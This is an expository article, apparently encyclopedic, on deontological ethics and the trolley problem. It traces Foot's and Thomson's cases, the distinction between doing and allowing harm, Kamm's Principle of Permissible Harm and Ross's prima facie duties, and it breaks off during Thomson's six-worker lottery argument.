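# Deontological ethics and the trolley problem

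## Duty-based ethics and the runaway trolley

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may kill someone to save several others. Philosophers discuss it mostly through short imaginary cases, which they use to test theories of right and wrong, especially the duty-based theories known as deontology.

In the first case, Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can pull a lever to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person who also cannot escape. If she does nothing, the five will die.

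In the second case, Footbridge, a trolley is again heading for five people, but there is no lever. The bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. If she pushes him over the railing, the trolley will kill him and stop before it reaches the five. Jumping in front of the trolley herself would not stop it.

Most people think that the bystander may pull the lever but may not push the man. In each case, one person dies if she acts and five die if she does not, so acting produces what the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called "a net saving of four lives" in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). Because the number of deaths cannot distinguish the two cases, the puzzle is to find out what does.

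Trolley cases leave out detail on purpose, because the one and the five are supposed to be alike in every way that matters morally. Thomson imagines that the five might instead be Mafia members dressed as workmen, who have tied the one workman to the side track hoping that somebody will turn the trolley onto him. A bystander who knew this would face a different decision. Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares trolley cases to scientific experiments. Philosophers build a case in which one theory implies that an act is permissible and a rival theory implies that it is not, then ask which implication seems right. People sometimes object that in real life one should make sure there is a third option. Kamm replies that this may be true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the theories.

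### What consequentialists say, and what deontologists add

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. For example, a consequentialist has reason to keep a promise only because of the effects of keeping or breaking it, such as the disappointment of the person who relied on it.

For a consequentialist, neither trolley case is hard. One death is a better result than five, so the bystander should pull the lever. Alex Voorhoeve (2009) explains in *Frances Kamm* that she should push the man for the same reason. Both acts are obligatory, provided that nothing else important follows from them, so a bystander does wrong if she leaves the lever alone or spares the man on the bridge.

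Consequentialists disagree about what makes a result good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) lists several answers. Utilitarians count happiness or welfare, some other consequentialists also care how fairly people share it, and a few include respect for rights among the good things to maximise. This last group can sound like deontologists, but they still want to maximise respect for rights by whatever means. Some consequentialists assess rules or character traits by their results and judge acts only indirectly. They could refuse to push, on the grounds that people do better overall under a rule against killing the innocent. The trolley cases bear most directly on consequentialists who assess acts one at a time. Hallvard Lillehammer notes in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem* that strict act consequentialists deny any basic moral difference between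 cases of this kind.

Deontology, from the Greek word for duty, is the family of moral theories that forbid or require some acts for reasons other than how good their results are. Deontologists still consider results, and one who pulls the lever in Switch presumably does so because five deaths are worse than one. But they hold that results alone do not determine what a person ought to do, and they express this through three ideas: constraints, permissions and agent-relative reasons.

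A constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to a person, even when crossing it would produce more good. A surgeon, for instance, may not kill a healthy patient for his organs, even to save five others. According to Kamm, a constraint has priority over the greater good rather than just weighing heavily against it, so one may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint. On the most familiar deontological theories, this holds even when breaking the constraint once would stop other people from breaking it several times.

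A permission here is a freedom to do something other than what would have the best results. Most people think a parent may save her own child even if she could have saved two other children instead. Without such permissions, every act would be either obligatory or wrong, and nobody could do more than duty requires, so a stranger who gave up his life to save two others would only have done what he had to.

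Agent-relative reasons take a little more explaining. An agent-relative reason is one that belongs to a particular person, as a woman's promise to meet a friend gives her a reason to turn up that a passer-by does not have. The philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed a test for telling such reasons from agent-neutral ones, which apply to everybody alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates it with a phone call. Suppose that someone, *p*, has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. There are two general principles that might lie behind that reason:

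- For any person *p* and any act, if the act will make someone happy, *p* has a reason to do it.
- For any person *p* and any act, if the act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has a reason to do it.

On the first principle, the reason is agent-neutral. The friendship is incidental, since *p* would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. On the second, the reason is agent-relative because its condition refers to *p*. The same distinction applies to killing. A reason for everyone to reduce the number of killings is agent-neutral, while a reason that *I* not kill is agent-relative and gives each person a different aim. My aim is that I not kill, and yours is that you not kill. Many deontologists think that constraints rest on agent-relative reasons.

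Deontologists disagree about what makes it wrong to violate a constraint. In agent-centred theories, the wrong lies in what the agent intends or does, while in victim-centred theories it lies in violating the victim's rights, especially the right not to be used merely as a means to other people's good (an idea with roots in Immanuel Kant). The two kinds of theory can lead to different judgments of the same act. If a bystander diverts the trolley because he hates the man on the side track, he acts wrongly under a theory based on intention, but permissibly under one based only on whether saving the five depended on using the man's body.

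### Explaining, justifying and deciding

Someone who offers to solve the trolley problem may be trying to explain why Switch and Footbridge differ, to justify the usual verdicts that pulling the lever is acceptable and pushing is not, or to decide what the bystander ought to do, which could go against those verdicts. Writers easily shift from one of these aims to another, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

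In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2016) distinguishes a descriptive trolley problem, about why people judge as they do, from a normative one, about when we ought to approve of trading one life for several. He finds that people's judgments depend partly on whether the agent pushes the victim using her own muscular force. This factor may well help explain the judgments, but it is a poor candidate for justifying them. Greene remarks that if a friend called from the tracks for moral advice, you would probably not answer that it depends on whether she would have to push someone or flip a switch.

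Greene thinks that if the feature driving our judgments were one that, on reflection, ought to drive them, the normative problem would be more or less solved, because we could restate the psychological rule as a moral one. If the feature looks irrelevant once we know about it, the judgment itself becomes suspect. A discovery about psychology can therefore matter to ethics without any attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". A deontologist who has found a principle that fits the cases still has much work to do. According to Voorhoeve, critics of consequentialism who appeal to intuitions about such cases must find principles that explain the intuitions and show that those principles reflect important moral values.

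Philosophers do not always try both to explain how the two trolley cases differ and to justify the principle that separates them. In *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, Pauline Kleingeld (2020) draws on Kant's idea of using someone merely as a means to give a principled account of the difference. She states that she does not justify the prohibition on using people in that way, or fully settle whether the bystander may pull the lever. Even if her account succeeds, it does not give a reader who doubts the prohibition a reason to leave the man on the bridge alone.

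The act consequentialist, by contrast, can decide both cases and argue for her decision, but it contradicts what most people think about the push. Her theory doesn't explain why they recoil from it, so she needs a separate account of human psychology.

### Where the cases came from

The British philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original trolley case, which involved a tram, in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Parliament legalised abortion in most of the United Kingdom that year. Foot was examining the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used in the abortion debate. According to this doctrine, harm that a person intends, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than equal harm that she merely foresees.

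Foot's paper describes the driver of a runaway tram, not a person at a lever or on a footbridge. The driver can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one man on the second. Foot compares him with a judge facing rioters who demand a culprit for a crime and threaten bloodshed, which the judge can prevent only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. She supposes that the mob holds five hostages, so that both cases weigh five lives against one. She then asks why we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, when most of us would be appalled at the framing. Her answer draws on the difference between duties not to injure people and duties to help them. Lillehammer points out that she denied arguing for any general conclusion and offered the cases as analogies that might throw some light on a hard question.

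Thomson named the puzzle nine years later, in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). She asked why the driver may turn the trolley to save five people when a surgeon may not cut up a healthy person to save five, and called this "a lovely, nasty difficulty". The paper also included the man on the footbridge and a case in which an innocent passenger, instead of the driver, has to decide whether to turn the trolley. In her 1985 paper, Thomson replaced the passenger with a passerby who has to decide after the driver has fainted, a case now usually called Switch.

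Philosophers have used the name "trolley problem" for different questions. In 1976 Thomson applied it to the contrast between the driver and the surgeon, and in 1985 to that between the bystander and the surgeon. Later she reserved it for the contrast between the bystander pulling the lever and toppling the man. She came to regret having "muddied the water", though she doubted that it had done much harm. Kamm prefers to treat the problem more broadly, as a challenge to anyone who believes in a constraint against harming people for the sake of a greater good. They must explain exactly what the constraint forbids if it allows the bystander to turn the trolley and so kill someone.

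The lever is a difficult case for deontologists, who disagree about whether the bystander may pull it. In 1985 Thomson thought that the bystander may turn the trolley, but in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she argued that he may not. If she was right in 2008, Switch and Footbridge do not differ morally, and it remains only to explain why most people believe that they do. Kamm still thinks that turning the trolley is permissible, and so does William FitzPatrick, who argues that Thomson should not have changed her mind. Helen Frowe argues that the bystander *must* turn it. Peter Graham, in reply to her, defends the bystander who leaves the lever alone.

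There is far less disagreement about pushing the man off the bridge. By 1985, everyone Thomson had asked about the case had told her that pushing him would be wrong, and she still thought so herself in 2008. Kamm agrees, and thinks it would also be wrong for a driver who will otherwise run over the five himself to press a button that tips the man off the bridge.

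## The driver and the surgeon: killing compared with letting die

Foot answered her own puzzle by arguing that the tram driver has to choose whom to kill, while someone who could kill one person for his organs has to choose between killing and letting die. In Driver, the tram case, most people think the driver should steer towards the one man. In Surgeon, hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may kill his healthy patient to save five others.

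The surgeon is Thomson's example. Foot wrote more loosely of killing people to get "spare parts" for patients, or of killing one person to make a serum from his body. She compared this with a choice doctors sometimes make. Suppose a patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug to survive, and five others arrive who each need only a fifth of it. Foot thought we would feel bound to save the five and let the one die, though with regret. If doctors may let one patient die to save five, it is not obvious why they may not kill one to save five.

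Foot's judge, who can stop a riot only by framing an innocent man, raises the same difficulty. Unlike the driver, he would corrupt the system of justice. Foot agreed that this matters, but she also considered a case without it, in which a private citizen kills an innocent man and passes him off as the culprit. The idea still horrifies us, even though no court has done anything wrong.

### Two kinds of duty

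Foot's solution relies on a distinction between negative duties not to harm people and positive duties to help them. The duties not to kill or rob are negative. Looking after one's children or aged parents is a positive duty, and Foot stretched the term to cover charity that nobody can strictly demand. She held that negative duties are generally stricter. A parent's duty to feed starving children is about as strict as a positive duty can be, yet a parent may not commit murder to get them food.

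She then asked which duties conflict in each case.

| Case | If the agent saves the five | If the agent spares the one | Duties in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | He kills one | He kills five | Negative against negative |
| Scarce drug | The doctors fail to help one | The doctors fail to help five | Positive against positive |
| Judge | He kills one | He fails to help five | Negative against positive |
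| Surgeon | He kills one | He fails to help five | Negative against positive |

The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The doctors with the drug will leave somebody without help, so they should help as many as they can. The surgeon is in a different position, because if he leaves the healthy person alone, his five patients die from their diseases and he has not killed them. At worst he fails in a duty to help them, which he could carry out only by breaking the stricter duty not to kill.

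The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose a tyrant will torture five people unless you torture one. If only the number of victims mattered, anyone could make it your duty to do something terrible by threatening to do something worse. Foot argued that your duty not to torture is stricter than your duty to prevent the tyrant from torturing, so you may refuse.

Her treatment of Driver depends on assuming, without argument, that the driver injures the five if he stays on course, even though he would do it by leaving the controls alone. This seems natural because he is driving the tram, but only this assumption separates his position from the surgeon's.

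Elizabeth Anscombe objected to Foot's verdict on the scarce drug in a reply that the *Oxford Review* printed directly after Foot's essay. She asked whom the doctor wrongs if he gives the whole dose to the one patient. None of the five, she argued, can say that the doctor owed him the drug, and the drug was not wasted. Anscombe accepted that the greater number of the five is a good reason to help them, but she denied that a doctor acts badly by not acting on it. If she was right, numbers do not settle a conflict between positive duties. Foot's view of the surgeon could still stand, since it depends only on negative duties being stricter than positive ones.

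Foot was also cautious about this view. She said that where we can help some people only by injuring others, "the whole matter is open to dispute". Her argument rules out inferring that the surgeon may kill one to save five because the driver may. It does not prove that it would be wrong for the surgeon to do so, and she allowed that injuring one person could be right if enough lives were at stake.

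### What counts as doing harm

Foot's solution depends on the act and omission distinction, often called the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. A reason that justifies letting someone die may therefore not justify killing him. Letting someone die can still be inexcusable. A man who starves his child to death, for example, is as much a murderer as one who uses poison.

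Foot illustrated the claim with two rescues in a later essay, *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In the first, you are driving to save five people from the incoming tide when you hear of one person in danger somewhere else. You don't have time to save him as well, so you leave him to die. In the second, a man is trapped on the narrow road to the five, and he is safe unless you drive over him to reach them. In both cases the one dies if you save the five, but Foot thought it clear that you may leave the man to die in the first and may not drive over him in the second.

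The distinction is also separate from what a person intends, which is the concern of the doctrine of double effect. Kamm describes a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, foreseeing that the drug will cause the patient's death. The doctor doesn't intend the death, but Kamm says he still kills the patient.

The difference between killing and letting die does not seem to depend on whether a person moves, although the words "act" and "omission" suggest that it does. Foot rejected that test in 1967, remarking that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest and she will suffocate unless he moves. If he keeps still, he seems to kill her.

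A person can also let someone die by acting. When a doctor switches off a respirator, many people think that she stops treating the patient and lets the disease take its course. Foot pointed out that the moral questions would be the same if respirators had to be switched on again every morning and the doctor did not switch the patient's on.

However, not everyone who switches off a respirator merely lets the patient die. Jeff McMahan compares the doctor with an enemy who sneaks into the hospital and turns off the machine. Fiona Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* discusses this pair and a similar one about a safety net. A man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put out for him. McMahan thinks that the firefighter allows the man to die if she moves the net to catch two other people, but that the man's enemy kills him if he pulls it away.

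The enemy's malice might affect our judgment, so Woollard gives both agents the same good motive. A man moves a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. He seems to kill the jumper if the net belongs to the jumper, but only to refuse him help if the net is his own. The movement and the motive are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

### Four accounts

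Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how the agent is related to the sequence of events that leads to the death, such as a poisoning or the course of a disease. An agent does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by failing to stop it or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. This works well for the doctor at the respirator, but the enemy also removes an obstacle, and it sounds wrong to say that he merely lets his victim die. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, concludes that Foot's account is promising but incomplete, because it lacks a way to distinguish keeping a sequence going from removing an obstacle to it.

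In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) returned to the distinction between action and inaction. In his account, an agent does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action. A person who drives past a drowning man is acting, but her driving explains his death only by explaining why she did not stop to help. Her most direct contribution is therefore an inaction, and she allows him to drown. Quinn's account has the opposite problem to Foot's. The doctor's most direct contribution is flipping the switch, so she would seem to kill her patient just as the enemy does. Quinn suggested that such cases might need special amendments to his account, but Woollard notes that he never said what they were.

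Kamm argues that a person you let die loses only life he would have had through your help, while a person you kill usually loses life he would have had without you, to which he has a stronger claim. She also asks who would be imposing on whom. If you swerve into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian, you accept the crash so as not to impose on him. If you have to hit the tree to rescue him from some other danger, he is imposing on you. Kamm thinks some killings share these features of letting die, and are then no harder to justify than letting die.

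Woollard's own account, set out in *If This Is My Body* (2013), keeps Foot's sequences and adds the question of what belongs to whom. In her examples, Victor is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder that a parked car would stop. Bob needs to get to hospital, so he drives the car away, and Victor dies. If the car is Bob's, he allows the death, because he has only withdrawn something of his own, but if it is Victor's, Bob does the harm, because he has taken away Victor's own protection.

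Woollard says that an agent does harm when some fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and allows harm when every relevant fact about his behaviour is only a background condition. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition, but it becomes part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim.

This fits the cases about nets and cars, but it means we can't tell whether someone did harm from a description of what happened unless we also know who was entitled to the thing he moved. Woollard accepts this, and thinks it appropriate for a distinction that is fundamentally about intruding on other people. Some philosophers instead treat removing barriers as a separate category, neither doing harm nor allowing it. The argument continues over pregnancy, where Reed and Hershenov (2026), in *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*,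 point out that a fetus depends on the woman for aid, whereas a man hit by a boulder did not depend on whoever pushed it.

### Two men and a bathtub

None of this would matter much if killing were no harder to justify than letting die. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels argued that the difference has no moral importance in itself. He criticized a statement by the American Medical Association that allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of some dying patients but never to end a life intentionally. Rachels thought this could be cruel, since a patient may suffer longer if doctors let him die than if they give him a lethal injection.

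To test the distinction between killing and letting die, James Rachels described two cases meant to be alike in every other way. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way and goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but he sees his cousin slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

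Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could say in his defence that he had only let the boy die, and this would carry at least some weight, but it carries none. According to Rachels, we think worse of killing in general because the killings we hear about are mostly murders for selfish reasons, while the people we hear of letting others die are mostly doctors with humane motives.

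The weak point in this argument is the generalization from Smith and Jones to all other cases. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the act and omission distinction, argued that it works only if a factor that matters anywhere makes the same difference everywhere. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the second part of her survey, describes a mountain rescue worker taking two badly injured men to hospital. In one version, he drives past a third man whom a boulder is about to crush, because the other two would die if he stopped. In the other, the boulder blocks the road, and he can get through only by pushing it onto the third man. Most people accept driving past and reject pushing, so generalizing from this pair would lead to the opposite conclusion, that the distinction does matter.

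Foot explained why the distinction between killing and letting die makes no difference in the bathroom case. Jones broke a strong positive duty to save the boy, based on ordinary charity and the special care we owe to children, while Smith broke a negative duty. Neither man had any excuse, so the two wrongs may be equally bad. The distinction matters when a reason is strong enough to override one duty but not the other. For example, saving five people from the tide justifies leaving one man without help, but not running him over.

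Quinn made a similar point about privacy. The police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission. Yet if they break in with no justification, they act at least as badly as a neighbour who does the same. How easily a right can be overridden is separate from how wrong it is to violate it without good reason.

The bathtub cases may also hide a difference. Richard Trammell compared them to two wines mixed with green persimmon juice. If you can't taste which is which, it doesn't follow that the wines are the same. Kamm proposes separating the cases by imagining that the dead boy could come back to life if somebody killed the man responsible. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose, but not Jones. Readers who don't share that judgment can still accept Kagan's objection, which holds even if Smith and Jones are equally bad.

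Bennett attacked the distinction differently, by asking what it consists in. On his analysis, you do harm if most of the ways you could have moved would not have led to it, and you allow harm if most of them would. Stated like that, the difference hardly seems to matter morally. Bennett added that killing is usually easy to avoid, while saving someone often takes effort, which could explain why we treat them differently.

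Quinn replied with two cases about a man named Henry. In the first, Henry will set off a bomb that kills Bill if Henry moves at all. In the second, the bomb will go off unless Henry moves, because dust will settle on a circuit. Henry can save five other people by moving in the first case and by keeping still in the second. It seems wrong for him to move and kill Bill, but permissible to keep still and let Bill die. Bennett's analysis classifies the first case as letting die and the second as killing, which suggests that he had not found the distinction people care about.

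### Whose body it is

Answering Rachels and Bennett does not show that the distinction between killing and letting die matters. As Woollard says, pairs of cases can establish at most that people treat it as important. A critic will still ask why it should matter how the victim died if you could have prevented the death either way, and whether the distinction comes from a wish to keep one's hands clean.

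Quinn's reply, which is the best positive argument for the distinction, begins with the man trapped on the road. Suppose that killing him were no harder to justify than letting him die. The rescuers could then drive over him whenever other people stood to gain more than he stood to lose, and would have to stop only when he stood to lose more. His refusal would make no difference in either case. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Quinn says that the man's body would then seem "to belong to the human community". For it to be his own, his say over it must be able to override the greater needs of others.

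The healthy person in Surgeon is in the same position. If we only count lives, five patients need his organs more than he does. Without a constraint against killing him, his heart and kidneys would be his only as long as nobody had a better use for them.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown why the protection should take this form. For instance, a rule that gave priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also give people some say over their bodies. That rule is absurd, but Quinn does not explain why a rule against doing harm is better.

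Woollard tries to explain why the distinction matters. Other people can intrude on what is yours by damaging it, or by having needs that oblige you to let them use it. If a thing really belongs to you, you need protection from both. A constraint against doing harm protects you from damage, and a permission to allow harm protects you from having to serve every need greater than your own. Bob may therefore refuse to use his car to save Victor if Bob would die as a result, but he may not push a boulder onto Victor to save himself.

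Woollard's argument starts from the premise that our bodies belong to us in this sense. She considers the objection that they might stand in a similar but weaker relation to us, one that gives us a privileged status but does not distinguish doing harm from allowing it. She finds it highly implausible that nothing genuinely belongs to anyone. But a determined consequentialist could accept that nothing does, and say that bodies are simply where people's welfare is located.

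The argument also leaves open how strong the protection is. Woollard describes it as significant but not absolute. For example, your car is still yours even if you have to use it to take a stranger with a heart attack to hospital. The protection must hold in some emergencies, or it would be worth little. But the idea that a person's body belongs to him does not settle whether saving five lives, or five thousand, is enough to override his refusal.

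Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a further worry about the distinction. Almost anything we do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, perhaps we should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh answers that doing harm is harder to justify only when, judged beforehand, the act raises someone's risk of harm. Most ordinary acts do not raise anyone's risk.

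### Someone who is not driving

Suppose the person who can turn the tram is not its driver. If she does nothing, she lets the five people on the track die, but if she turns the tram, she kills the one. Her negative duty not to kill conflicts with a positive duty to help, just as the surgeon's does. Foot argued that the driver should steer towards the one because he would kill somebody in any case and should kill as few as possible. This argument does not apply to her, since she kills nobody if she does nothing. Thomson objected that most people still think she may turn the tram.

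Foot's 1967 principle does not forbid the bystander to turn the trolley, since Foot had left conflicts between injury and aid open to dispute. But it gives no reason to treat her differently from the surgeon. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot said that a man who can switch the points should do so because he would divert a fatal sequence, not start a new one. Similarly, she thought we may divert a flood to a place where it will drown fewer people, but we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more.

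Foot's answer may not fit the rest of her theory. Woollard imagines a rock rolling down a tunnel towards a fork. One branch is empty and a man is trapped in the other. Jones reaches in and pushes the rock towards the man, who dies. Jones did not start the rock rolling, but he surely did harm rather than merely allowing it. If diverting a threat towards someone is a way of doing harm, the lone workman's right against interference ought to protect him from the tram, and Foot's answer doesn't explain why it doesn't.

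One response is that killing and letting die are morally equal when a threat is already on its way. Kamm tests this with a case in which five people are on each track. A bystander who turned the trolley would kill five people to save five, so if killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it should not matter whether she turned it. Kamm thinks she clearly must not. If so, killing is still harder to justify than letting die even when the threat is already on its way, and anyone who permits the bystander to turn the trolley from five people to one must find something that outweighs this difference in her case but not in the surgeon's.

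## The bystander at the switch: turning a threat onto someone else

A bystander who pulls the lever kills one person rather than let five die, just as the surgeon would, yet most people think she may pull it. Thomson granted in 1985 that a trolley driver, unlike a bystander, is responsible for the people his trolley might hit. But she thought anyone who sees a boulder or an avalanche heading for five people may deflect it towards one, even though nobody is in charge of such a threat.

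Killing may still be harder to justify than letting die. But that can't be the whole reason the surgeon must not operate, because it would also forbid the bystander from turning the trolley.

Thomson also found a problem with the other half of Foot's answer, that the driver may turn because killing five is worse than killing one. Suppose the surgeon poisoned his five patients himself, hoping to inherit their money, and now repents. He will have killed five people if they die, but only one if he saves them by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. He still must not operate. Thomson argues that a person chooses among the acts open to him now. The driver can drive into five people or into one, but the surgeon has already given the poison, so he can only kill the young man or let the patients die, and he may not kill someone to improve his own moral record.

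Thomson concluded that "kill" and "let die" are too blunt for this problem. She proposed looking at how the agent kills the one and saves the five.

### Redirecting a danger

Thomson doubted the simplest explanation of the difference, that the surgeon infringes his victim's right to life and the bystander does not. If the main track were empty and the bystander turned the trolley onto the workman for no reason, she would plainly infringe his right. Anyone who thinks the workman loses this right when five other people are in danger has to explain why the surgeon's healthy patient keeps his. It would be circular to reply that the workman lacks the right because the bystander may turn the trolley, if his lacking it was supposed to explain why she may.

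The workman did not agree to the risk by taking the job, since nobody asked him. Thomson thought it would be equally permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley if all six people were children or had been shoved out of helicopters.

She therefore supposed that the bystander and the surgeon both infringe a right to life. In the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's phrase, rights "trump" utilities, so a net saving of four lives is not enough to justify either of them. The bystander has a further justification because she meets two conditions:

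- She saves the five by making the very thing that threatens them threaten one person instead.
- The steps by which she does this do not themselves infringe any stringent right of his.

The surgeon does not meet the first condition, because organ failure threatens his patients and he does not turn that threat onto the young man. In a cleaner example from Thomson, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the only way to hold it up is to run a pump that releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. She thinks we may not run the pump, but that if fumes from the building next door were already drifting towards the five, we may deflect them towards the one.

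Pushing the man off the footbridge fails the second condition because it infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Turning a trolley onto a track infringes nobody's rights, so if the trolley missed the workman, the bystander would have done him no wrong.

Thomson required the right to be stringent because of a case in which the bystander can work the switch only with a sharp tool, and the only one available is a nailfile belonging to the workman. People told Thomson that the bystander may use it, and she agreed with some reluctance. Another of her cases, which involves a promise, caused more disagreement. A mayor has set out picnic tables on a disused track and guaranteed the convalescents from the local hospital that no trolley will ever come down it. One of them is eating lunch there when the mayor finds himself beside the switch. Thomson thought he obviously may not turn the trolley,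 and was surprised that some people thought he may.

The account also has to cover less direct ways of pushing. If the man on the bridge is leaning on a low handrail, the bystander can topple him just by wobbling it, and wobbling a handrail infringes no right. Thomson replied that the means include everything the bystander has to bring about for the trolley to threaten the man, including toppling him. Graham (2017), in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, describes a button that turns the trolley onto an empty side track and also starts a machine that pushes a man into its path. He regards this as a counterexample because pressing the button is wrong even though nobody has a right that the bystander not press it. But Thomson's reply seems to cover this case too, since the trolley cannot threaten the man until the machine has pushed him.

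Another of Graham's cases is harder for Thomson to explain. The bystander turns the trolley onto an empty track, where it hits a cliff and starts an avalanche that kills a man below. Graham thinks the bystander may do this, and it would be odd if she could kill a workman with the trolley but not this man with the snow. Yet Thomson wrote that we may not kill one to save five "except by making what threatens the five itself threaten the one". That would rule out turning the trolley here, because the trolley itself never threatens the man. Thomson could drop "except" and say that redirecting a threat is only one way in which killing can be permissible, but then she could no longer explain why we may not run the pump.

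Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting a threat, and nothing else, should be exempt. Her evidence for the exemption was that it matched people's judgments, and the avalanche case weakens that evidence.

### Harm that comes from the rescue itself

In one of Kamm's examples, five people are sitting on a large turntable, a lazy Susan, in the path of a trolley. A bystander can't divert the trolley, but she can turn the lazy Susan to swing the five out of its way. Their weight in the new position will start a rockslide that kills someone else. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn it, and she has a principle that permits this.

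If the bystander could save the five only by sending a second trolley to knock the first one off course, and the second trolley would run over a man on its way, Kamm thinks sending it would be wrong. The man would die from something the bystander uses to get the five out of danger, whereas in the turntable case the five are already out of danger and their being in their new position kills a man.

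Her Principle of Permissible Harm generalises from such cases. Roughly, an act may harm some people if the harm results from the greater good itself or from part of it, but not if the harm is a mere means to that good or results directly from such a means.

Kamm argues that the principle allows pulling the lever, even though that looks like a means too. Where nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away *is* their being safe, not just a cause of it, in the way that emptying a glass is the same event as the water leaving it. She calls the one the "noncausal flip side" of the other. The workman's death then results from something that already amounts to the rescue. The same is true of the man under the avalanche.

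The word "directly" is there to separate two cases involving gas. Foot imagined doctors who could save five patients only by making a gas that would poison a sixth, and she thought they must not make it. Kamm agrees, but she thinks the doctors may use a gas that is harmless in itself, even if it disturbs the air and carries germs already in the building to another patient, who dies.

Kamm suggests that these distinctions matter morally because they reflect the relations between the people at risk. The bystander substitutes one possible victim for five others when she turns the trolley, but she subordinates the man in the second trolley's way to the usefulness of a tool when she sends it in. Kamm offers this only as a hypothesis, but without some explanation of this kind, the principle would list verdicts without explaining them.

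Kamm also argues from what the five may do to save themselves. They may not topple a man in front of the trolley, but they may step off the track even if the trolley then hits someone behind them, and they may hold up a shield that deflects it towards that person. If so, it is hard to see why they may not push the trolley away with their hands, or why a bystander may not do it for them. But a single person in the trolley's path could also step aside and leave five others to be hit. Kamm replies that he may favour himself, while a bystander with no special tie to him should favour the greater number.

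Kamm's principle faces a problem when the five are in two dangers at once. Suppose a runaway tractor is heading for them as well as the trolley. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will kill one person, but on its way it will also press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning it seems permissible. Yet the trolley's moving away only causes the five to be safe and does not amount to their being safe, because the tractor keeps coming until the trolley reaches the switch. Kamm's principle would therefore forbid turning the trolley. Kamm accepts that the principle needs revising. Turning the trolley may be permissible as long as the one dies from the removal of something that would have killed the five, even if other threats remain.

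Graham tentatively combines her approach with Thomson's. On his proposal, the lesser harm must result from the event that prevents the greater one, and no infringement of the victim's serious rights may help to cause either. This permits the avalanche and forbids the push. The proposal depends on identifying the event that prevents the greater harm, which Graham admits he can't fully define.

### Duties that can override one another

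The British philosopher W. D. Ross offered deontologists a much simpler approach in *The Right and the Good* (1930), long before anyone wrote about trolleys. He thought that we have several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, including duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs we have done, help other people and avoid harming them. Each would settle what we ought to do if nothing opposed it, but any of them can be outweighed by another. Ross held that the duty not to harm is generally more stringent than the duty to help, but he gave no fixed ranking, so we have to judge each case.

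A follower of Ross can say that the bystander's duty not to kill the workman is real, and that the need of five people outweighs it. This explains why someone might pull the lever and still feel bad about it. Ross held that a person who rightly breaks a promise to help someone in distress should feel some compunction, and owes the other party something to make up for it. In 1985, Thomson made a similar point about the workman, who did not offer his life for the five; "the bystander volunteered it for him". She thought this might wrong him, even though it was permissible.

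Surgeon is a problem for Ross's view because the same two duties conflict and the numbers are the same. If the duty to save five outweighs the duty not to kill one at the lever, it should also do so in the clinic. Ross's follower can reply that the duty not to kill weighs more when killing means cutting a man up for his organs. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the duty weighs more there, and Ross thought that no formula could explain this. Thomson's and Kamm's principles, though complicated, are at least attempts to explain it.

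### Six workers and a lottery

By the time of *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson had given up her own answer. Graham traces the change to an example about a doorbell. Nicholas is wired to a battery, and pressing the bell will kill him. Thomson came to think he therefore has a right that you not press it, as strong as his right that you not kill him. By the same reasoning, the workman has a right that the bystander not turn the trolley, and her second condition fails. Graham objects that this counts one right twice, because Nicholas's right not to be killed already explains why you must not press the bell.

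Thomson replaced the account with an argument about what the workers would have wanted beforehand. Suppose six workers draw lots each morning to decide which five will work on the main track and which one will work on the side track. If a trolley runs away and bystanders never turn trolleys, the five will die, so each worker's risk of death before the draw is 5/6. If bystanders always turn trolleys in such cases, only the worker on the side track will die, so each worker's risk is 1/6. Before the draw, all six have the same reason to prefer that bystanders turn trolleys, including the worker who will die as a result.

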